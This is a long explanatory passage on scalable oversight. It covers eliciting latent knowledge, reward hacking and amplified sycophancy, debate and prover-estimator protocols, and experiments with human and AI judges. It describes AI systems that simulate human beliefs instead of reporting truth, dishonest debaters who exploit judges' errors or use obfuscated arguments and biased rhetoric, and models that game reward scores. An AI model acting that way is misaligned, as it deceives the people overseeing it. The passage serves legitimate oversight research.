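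The developer therefore adds a reporter, a part of the model that can access the system's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People give the correct answers for many situations they can understand, and the developer trains the reporter on those answers. This training could produce either of two very different reporters.

- A direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
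- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters agree wherever people can see what is happening, but on the hidden theft the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Suppose the developer has 10,000 labelled situations and people were fooled in 50 of them. The translator contradicts those 50 labels and the simulator contradicts none, so training favours the simulator. If people had made no mistakes, both would fit the labels equally well, and the data would not determine which one training finds.

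Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imaginary conversation with a model that calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks whether it is now completely honest, the model answers yes.

Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work even in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they find a single plausible counterexample. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to favouring reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state. A simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

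These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it does. A direct translator may well be simpler in practice, because the system has already worked out what happened, and a learner may prefer a simple rule that misses a few labels to a complicated one that fits them all. But the translator might be harder to learn if the system is far more capable than its judges and represents the world in terms with no easy equivalent in human language.

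### Whether gentler training and better rewards are enough

Many developers would reply that they can contain these effects by limiting optimisation and improving their reward models. The covariance formula partly supports them, because when s is small, a behaviour changes by roughly s times its covariance with the reward. In the worked case with a gap of one unit, s = 0.1 raises the endorsing share from 30 to only 32 per cent. But the same formula applies to useful behaviours. One that also starts at 30 per cent and scores one unit higher would gain only 2 points too, so a developer who wants a much better model has to optimise harder.

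*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), explains why stopping training early may help. At first, replies with higher scores tend to be better. As optimisation continues, the model produces replies unlike those the reward model learned from, and the scores stop tracking quality. A developer who can measure quality separately can stop before that happens. But on a hard question there may be no separate measure, and the score may keep rising after the answers start to get worse.

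A better reward model helps if it uses information that the old one lacked. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, training that had previously failed produced a gain of 23 points, in large part because the reward model had access to the full passages. But a reward model that only predicts raters more accurately also predicts their biases more accurately. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model that fits raters' preferences as well as possible, and the amplification still occurs. Replacing the raters does not necessarily solve this either. Wang and colleagues point out that AI judges pass on their own biases, and that automatic checks of a final answer can reward a lucky guess or invented reasoning.

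Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise repair, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

penalty = (1/s) × ln(average of exp(s × r) for endorsing replies / average of exp(s × r) for other replies)

or zero if this is negative. In the worked case it is exactly 1, which cancels the gap and keeps the endorsing share at 30 per cent. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least. They did not test it themselves, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

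The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model trained to avoid the penalty may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know whether the user's belief is false. That is easy for a trivia question with a known answer, but if the user believes a particular railway route is the best, the developer may not know whether to penalise agreement or reward it.

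Training therefore amplifies a human error when replies containing it score higher than the alternatives, and otherwise tends to reduce it. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward favoured the error on only a minority of prompts. This is encouraging, but they could count those prompts only because they knew the right answers, so the share for hard questions could be much smaller or much larger.

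## Splitting a hard question into steps a person can check

Training reduces errors when raters mostly judge correctly, so one fix is to ask them only about things they can judge. A rater with a minute and no calculator can't tell which of the two loans costs less overall. But the answer follows from two repayment tables with 180 monthly lines in total, and the same rater could check almost any single line. In the first month of the ten-year loan, for instance, the interest is a twelfth of 4 per cent of 10,000 euros, or 33.33 euros. Several scalable oversight methods rest on the hope that people who are unreliable on a whole question are reliable on its small parts, and that AI systems can help split the question.

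### Amplification and HCH

Paul Christiano's version of the idea starts from a thought experiment. Someone deciding whether to close a cracked bridge sends smaller questions to copies of themselves, such as how much load the bridge can carry and how long ambulances would take by another route. Each copy can split its question further and send the parts to more copies, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Each person then combines the answers they get back. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because everyone consulted can consult others. If each person asks ten questions and there are six levels below the first person, the bottom level has a million copies.

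Iterated amplification trains a model to stand in for the copies. The researcher Beth Barnes explained the procedure on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers larger questions by passing parts of them to that model, and a second model is trained to imitate the two working together. Each repetition adds a level to the tree, until one model imitates the whole tree.

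The person still has to think of the right questions. If nobody in the tree asks whether lorries will keep using the bridge, no copy will consider it. In debate, this job falls to an opponent who has a reason to find the weak point.

### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
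2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
4. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Developers train the debaters on the results, much as they have trained Go programs by having them play against themselves. Afterwards they can use a debater's opening answer without holding a debate. Irving and colleagues hypothesize that the best strategy in this game is to give true and useful answers. This depends on a claim they call central, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

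"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The traveller prefers Bali because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice has no answer, so Bali wins. The traveller might have felt sure of the answer after any of these statements, but would have been wrong to rule out Bali after the one about the passport.

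The traveller never hears about beaches, jet lag or the price of the flight. If Alice is a skilled debater and chose the passport as her best objection, its failure is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. A person can therefore judge one line of argument instead of reading the whole tree of possible arguments, which is far too large. Two rules keep debates short. A debater has to defeat only one of the opponent's points, and a debater who changes answers loses. If Alice had responded to Bob by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

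Debate can also need fewer steps than amplification. Suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the traveller can reliably compare any two. Ideal debaters need only two opening statements, since Bob can beat any choice except the best by naming a better one. Amplification needs a tree of pairwise comparisons about ten levels deep.

All of this assumes debaters of similar strength. If Alice is much better than Bob, she may get away with lies that he can't refute. If both are weak, they will miss important arguments, though Irving and Askell hope that misleading the judge would still be a losing strategy.

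### What ideal debaters could settle

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a fast algorithm that never errs and give the debaters unlimited computing power. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if there is a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates alternate in the same way:

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … the judge sides with Alice

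Games of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's size. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with limited memory but may take an enormous amount of time. The judge alone could settle only problems in P, and a judge checking evidence from a single AI system could settle those in NP.

Counting primes shows how the debaters help the judge. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. Bob asks for the number in each half of the range, and Alice has to give two figures that add up to 78,499, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge, who has only done some additions so far, tests whether that number is prime and finds that Alice is wrong, whereas she could have won by giving the true count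 at the start.

Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, since no real system can solve every problem in PSPACE and no person is an error-free algorithm. But the theorem does show that a judge who cannot work out an answer may still be able to supervise a system that can.

### Reading 23 bits out of a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice argues that the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1.

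1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the final gate if Alice wrote 1 there. If there is no such gate, Bob accepts.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

If every gate follows from its inputs, the final value must be correct. A false answer therefore needs at least one false gate, which Bob can find by redoing the computation. If Alice is honest, Bob has nothing to point to. Naming one gate among s takes log₂(s) bits, and the three values take one bit each:

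bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

A circuit with a million gates needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and one with a billion gates needs only 33. Twenty of the 23 bits identify which gate to check, so the judge makes just one judgment, about that gate. In the loan question, Alice would write out all 180 lines, Bob would pick one, and the rater would check that month's interest.

No other procedure could reduce the judge's reading much further. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. They also prove that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

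The result assumes that the judge never errs, that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and that everyone knows the circuit in advance. Arithmetic nearly meets the last condition, but nobody has a circuit for deciding whether a surgeon was negligent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the open problems include human judgments of value and debaters with limited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) had already relaxed the assumption about computing power. Under its rules, the debater who argues for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited time. But that debater has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation was short.

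### A judge who is wrong about some steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge would misjudge ten of them. If someone picked the disputed step at random, the judge would be right 99 per cent of the time. But in a debate, Alice and Bob pick the step. A dishonest Alice can place the argument's only flaw in a step where the judge will miss it, so an honest Bob who points to the flaw loses. If the argument has no flaw, a dishonest Bob can beat an honest Alice by pointing to a sound step that the judge will wrongly reject. A judge who is right about 99 per cent of the steps can therefore side with the dishonest debater whenever the other is honest.

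The debaters would have to know which steps the judge gets wrong, but training on thousands of verdicts is a good way to learn that. Checking one disputed step takes the judge much less time than reading all 1,000, though one misjudged step anywhere in the argument can still decide the outcome.

Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also makes a person more likely to reject a true one by mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who reviews one AI system's argument through a series of small checks and sometimes carries them out wrongly. If a false claim passes each check half the time and a true one 97 per cent of the time, 3 per cent of false claims and 86 per cent of true ones survive five checks. After ten checks, 0.1 per cent of false claims and 74 per cent of true ones survive. Zhang and colleagues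 also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

In a May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving suggested a way to allow for systematic mistakes. It treats people as a fallible oracle, a source that a procedure can question without seeing how it reaches its answers. Irving assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. To prepare for the worst case, the protocol lets Bob choose which questions the oracle gets wrong.

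- Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
- Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
- The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives a share ε of the answers being wrong. Suppose μ consists of 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob may mark 100 of them. A proof that depends on one answer fails because Bob marks that question, but a claim that rests on a majority of 301 favourable answers survives because at least 201 of them remain.

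Bob's rule would be too large to write down, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob and asking the copy about each question. The judge can sample questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't mark too many. The frozen copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

The choice of μ is a deeper difficulty. People might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, almost all of which fall within that 1 per cent. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they can't tell from this how often people answer them wrongly.

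Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could set ε. An experiment can measure people's error rate only on questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them. Irving replied that developers could sometimes compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little. The second option bases ε on the system's progress rather than on how often people are wrong, and Irving admitted that it "isn't amazing".

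Dai also offered an analogy in which the question is whether a certain computer program ever stops, and the judge can consult an oracle that knows this about every program. The programs relevant to this one are a tiny share of all programs, so Bob can mark every one of them, making the oracle useless to Alice. The same could happen with the bridge, because questions about one bridge are a tiny share of all engineering questions. An allowance of 1 per cent of the whole field would let Bob rewrite every answer that matters. Measuring errors only over questions about the bridge would prevent this, but a developer would then need to know that people are rarely wrong about that bridge. Irving did not address the analogy in his reply.

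### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even if the judge is right about every step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they found in 2020 while testing debate with people as the two debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, though neither could say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

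For example, a quick test can prove that a number has factors without finding them, and for a number hundreds of digits long, finding them may be practically impossible. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She picks some value X and argues that the number has no factor below X and none above it. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in two, and he has to guess again. Almost any range the judge ends up checking will contain no factor, so Alice's argument looks sound.

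Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn that finding factors is hard and distrust arguments like this one. They worry more about ordinary subjects, because they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater supports an answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has probably made several false claims that sound reasonable, and doesn't need to know which ones are false.

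The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because many honest arguments look the same. An expert may know the answer from years of experience but have to justify it to a layperson through dozens of small steps. The opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, as an honest opponent of an obfuscated argument would. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the largest disagreement about any final step was whether its probability was about 100 per cent or 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

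Checking steps at random works if an argument is short or if a false conclusion would require many flaws. But if only one of 1,000 steps is flawed, checking one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge. In the last round, Alice's reward is

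direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Earlier rounds reward Alice in a similar way for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimate for a claim and Bob's estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent probability of being true, but gives zero probability to all ten being true. If Alice picks a part and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she can expect to gain only if she knows something that Bob's estimates leave out.

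The guarantee for an honest Alice needs two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, except on a small share of the original questions. The argument must also be stable. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. A 1 per cent chance of error in each study then gives at most a 4 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion. If a proof has 1,000 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 1,000, and the same chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time.

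Stability protects honest arguments from losing, but a dishonest Alice loses on average even without it, provided that Bob can use somewhat more computing power than she can. The method therefore errs towards rejecting true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones but means that debate can't confirm some things both debaters know. The computing power Bob needs rises steeply with the number of parts in each split, and the proof's formula for it includes a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

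*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the parts, in which case Alice loses, or picks a part at random for further debate, with parts that matter more being more likely to be picked. If Alice's claim is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of moving to a false part.

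With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 repetitions catch it with 95 per cent probability. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 parts. But if Alice says that only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single bad study would overturn the result, so Bob can reject the argument as too delicate.

This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many questions as the earlier one did, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box. Long chains of reasoning in which every step matters will therefore need another method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts of an argument, while debate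 handles the less exact evidence.

Both protocols deal with flaws that debaters can't find, but neither deals with mistakes by the judge. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier formal work on debate treats human judgments as the definition of what is correct. Under that definition, if people are sure that a diagonal crack in a beam is harmless, an "honest" Alice agrees with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols.

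### Strong and weak judges

Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies the judge's qualities. For example, the judge might be an employer who tends to favour applicants with white-sounding names. If one debater points out that the case against an applicant rests only on the name, an employer willing to correct the bias will reject that case, and training will make such arguments rarer. An employer who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias will reward them, and the debaters will learn to supply more. Irving and Askell conjecture that debate improves the answers of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the answers of those below it.

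They call the threshold "only intuition" and give reasons why it might not be much use. There may be a wide middle region where debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms, or the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The example of the 1,000 steps gives another reason for doubt, because a judge who was right about 99 per cent of them could still side with a dishonest debater against an honest one every time. Whether a judge is good enough seems to depend less on the overall error rate than on whether a debater can exploit the errors.

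Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that the PSPACE theorem implies that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. But the theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, so it does not show how many mistakes are tolerable. If people are not good enough judges, developers could select better ones, train them, combine their votes or restrict debate to questions that people judge well. Majority votes would help only with errors the judges don't share.

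Only trials with people can show how well methods for splitting a hard question into checkable steps work, and the results so far are mixed. *Confirmation Bias*, for example, reports two experiments in which simple oversight protocols gave no overall advantage.

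## Experiments on people judging with AI help

Tests of oversight need questions with gold answers that the judges don't know. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. Non-experts carry out a task with help from an AI model that is capable of doing it but that they cannot simply trust. Experts, whom the non-experts may not consult, supply the gold answers. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. In the case of the cracked beam, a layperson would discuss the photograph with a model and reach a verdict, which a structural engineer would then mark. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) says the aim is for non-experts to do the task reliably and have good reason to believe they have done so.

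Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. People chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions that tested either factual knowledge or reading comprehension. They scored higher than either unaided people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias* and found little sign of this. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. In a second set of conversations, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suspect that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The message counts don't prove this, because a hard question would both prolong a conversation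 and cause mistakes. On the reading questions, the number of messages made no clear difference.

If people did use this strategy, it will stop working as models improve. Suppose someone believes they know the answers to 30 per cent of the questions, gets 90 per cent of those right, and takes the model's answer for the rest. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of question, the person scores 27 + 49 = 76 per cent. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the person scores 93.5 per cent, less than the 95 per cent they would get by accepting every answer.

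### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia's team then chose questions that most people would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed alone, questioned an OpenAI model, typically for about seven minutes per question, and then answered again. They were not allowed to look anything up. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

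People working alone were right 55 per cent of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71 per cent of the time, significantly less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting its direct answers.

They lost those points by overruling the model when it was right. People answered correctly 72 of the 192 times the model's direct answer was wrong. The overall score implies that they answered wrongly about 103 of the 576 times it was right, so their checking lost more correct answers than it gained. At these rates, checking the model's answers is better than simply accepting them only if the model is right less than about 68 per cent of the time. People would probably defer more to a better model, but they would then catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

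Of the 72 successes, 20 happened because the model gave the right answer this time, not because people investigated well. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or both. *Confirmation Bias* notes that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or on one that deceives competently.

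Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, the people who had read both arguments did clearly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits older research in which considering the opposite possibility reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

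### Twenty minutes of research

The same team ran a second experiment to see whether more time and outside sources would help. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

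People given the list of suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time, and people without it 74 per cent. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would help a non-expert, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether good guidance would help. But even without the list, people who did 20 minutes of research were right no more often than if they had accepted GPT-4's answer without reading it.

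Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73 per cent of the time too, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the AI's answers may have lowered the best researchers' scores. This is worth testing, but ten people are too few to show it.

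After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. *Confirmation Bias* attributes the pattern to the bias in its title, suggesting that people's confidence in the whole answer rose whenever they found support for any part of it. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it, would have a similar effect. Another possible explanation is that some questions fooled GPT-4 because the easily available evidence is misleading, and that evidence would mislead a layperson too. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to track the confidence of many people who investigate the same questions without seeing an answer first.

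Hiding the AI's answer may not prevent the bias in practice, because judges can often guess the answer. Someone whose job is to decide whether a model is safe knows that the model's answer would be yes, and probably works for a company that hopes the model is safe.

### Which parts of an AI's work to show

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied a task on which an AI system was already better than the people checking it. Online workers judged whether sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The researchers also built an AI rater that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence. On 1,918 sentences, the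 AI rater was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of several people.

The AI rater did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people were right 71.3 per cent. Giving people these sentences and leaving the rest to the AI rater raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, higher than either achieved alone. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

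They then tested nine kinds of help on the sentences they had assigned to people. The most useful was a list of search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI rater's verdict was right, this evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

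Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy to 86 per cent when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. Warnings that the AI's conclusions could be mistaken did not prevent over-reliance. When Jain and colleagues showed two opposing cases side by side, as in a very short debate, people's accuracy changed little. They may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as any other kind of help.

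When people were given evidence and the work was divided in the same way, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because the trial was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, experienced raters without help were right on 82.7 per cent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent for individuals in the first round. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full package of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

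Dividing the work by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person would check. A model trained on the combined verdicts would learn from those mistakes as though they were correct. For harder tasks, the method needs an AI rater that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and developers can confirm this only on questions with gold answers.

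### Debates before human judges

Early trials of debate gave mixed results, as Carro and colleagues recount. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that, when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. In the trials with a single adviser, researchers usually assigned it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50 per cent, which is an easy standard to beat.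 An ordinary model instead argues for the answer it prefers, and *Confirmation Bias* reports finding no published trial in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a modern model arguing for its preferred answer.

In a 2026 trial with 507 people, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. Each person saw two statements about a little-known development in science or technology. For example, one pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One statement was that the United States banned it, and the other was that the government funded research and concluded that it was not viable. People chose a statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

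The main result comes from 92 of these people, of whom 41.3 per cent were right before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way.

Some improvement was likely even if the debates didn't help, because more than half of this group started with the wrong answer. If the 23 people who switched had been a random sample of the 92, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it, which accounts for roughly 4 of the 16 points. Considerably more of them actually moved to the right answer, so the debates do seem to have helped.

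Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. These results suggest that a lone adviser can make people surer without making them more accurate. They are weaker evidence that two advisers are better than one, because the groups' final accuracy differed by 9 points and, with so few people, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

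In another group, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original question before reading the debate, but the difference could be due to chance.

AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already. Gemma's drop needs another explanation, perhaps that the model was too weak to assess the arguments.

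### Juries of judges

A developer could also ask several people to judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues took 216 people from three of their experiments, sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined each group's answers afterwards. A simple majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and in 45 after it. When the researchers gave more weight to more confident members, the combined answer was right in 33 groups (45.8 per cent) before the debate and in 47 (65.3 per cent) after it.

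The 65.3 per cent is the highest accuracy people reached in the trial, but weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority did. Most of the rise comes from the debates, and voting adds about as much as Condorcet's formula predicts for three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

In one of these three experiments, people judged the debate alone and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy further: it was 63 per cent before and 62 per cent after.

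Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. Researchers instructed some judges to start from a true view of the topic and others from a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of copies that did not have to agree, outnumbered judges who started from the true view gave up the right answer 26 per cent of the time, while those who started from the false view gave up the wrong answer only 18 per cent of the time. The figures were reversed in panels of three that mixed different models and personas. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

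### When one side slants its rhetoric

In the trial by Carro and colleagues, both debaters followed the same instructions about how to argue. But a system trained on verdicts might learn that some styles win whatever the facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway human judges. In the experiment, 369 people each read one debate about a short detective mystery without seeing the story itself. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at a known bias, such as a weakness for long answers or technical language. This was sometimes the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the other side.

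The slanted rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker won 67 per cent of verdicts when it used the slanted rhetoric and 50 per cent when its opponent did, and the reported shift is half of that difference. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of slant, with estimated effects between 7 and 11 points. Only about 75 people saw each kind, and none of the effects was statistically significant on its own.

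In the debates without any slant, the first speaker won 71 per cent of verdicts, slightly more than when it used slanted rhetoric. The apparent benefit of slant therefore came from second speakers. Only 72 people judged the unslanted debates, so this pattern may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every speaker would gain 8.6 points from slanted rhetoric. The researchers also selected debates for their potential to sway a judge, and everyday rhetoric might have less effect.

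Only 30 per cent of people who read a slanted debate could say which side was slanted. Those who could chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other readers, but they were no better at identifying the culprit. The most confident people were right less than half the time, whereas in the science debates the most confident quarter or so of judges were right 75 per cent of the time. Weighting a jury's votes by confidence could therefore help on one kind of question and do harm on another.

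The paper's title overstates its evidence. About half of all verdicts were correct, even in the debates without slant, which is discouraging. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people for an answer before the debate, and no group judged the mysteries without a debate, so the trial cannot show whether debate helped or hurt. People found the culprit more often when the right accusation came first (63 per cent against 41). Speaking first may be an advantage, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the two in which the right accusation came first may have been easier.

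### How both findings can hold

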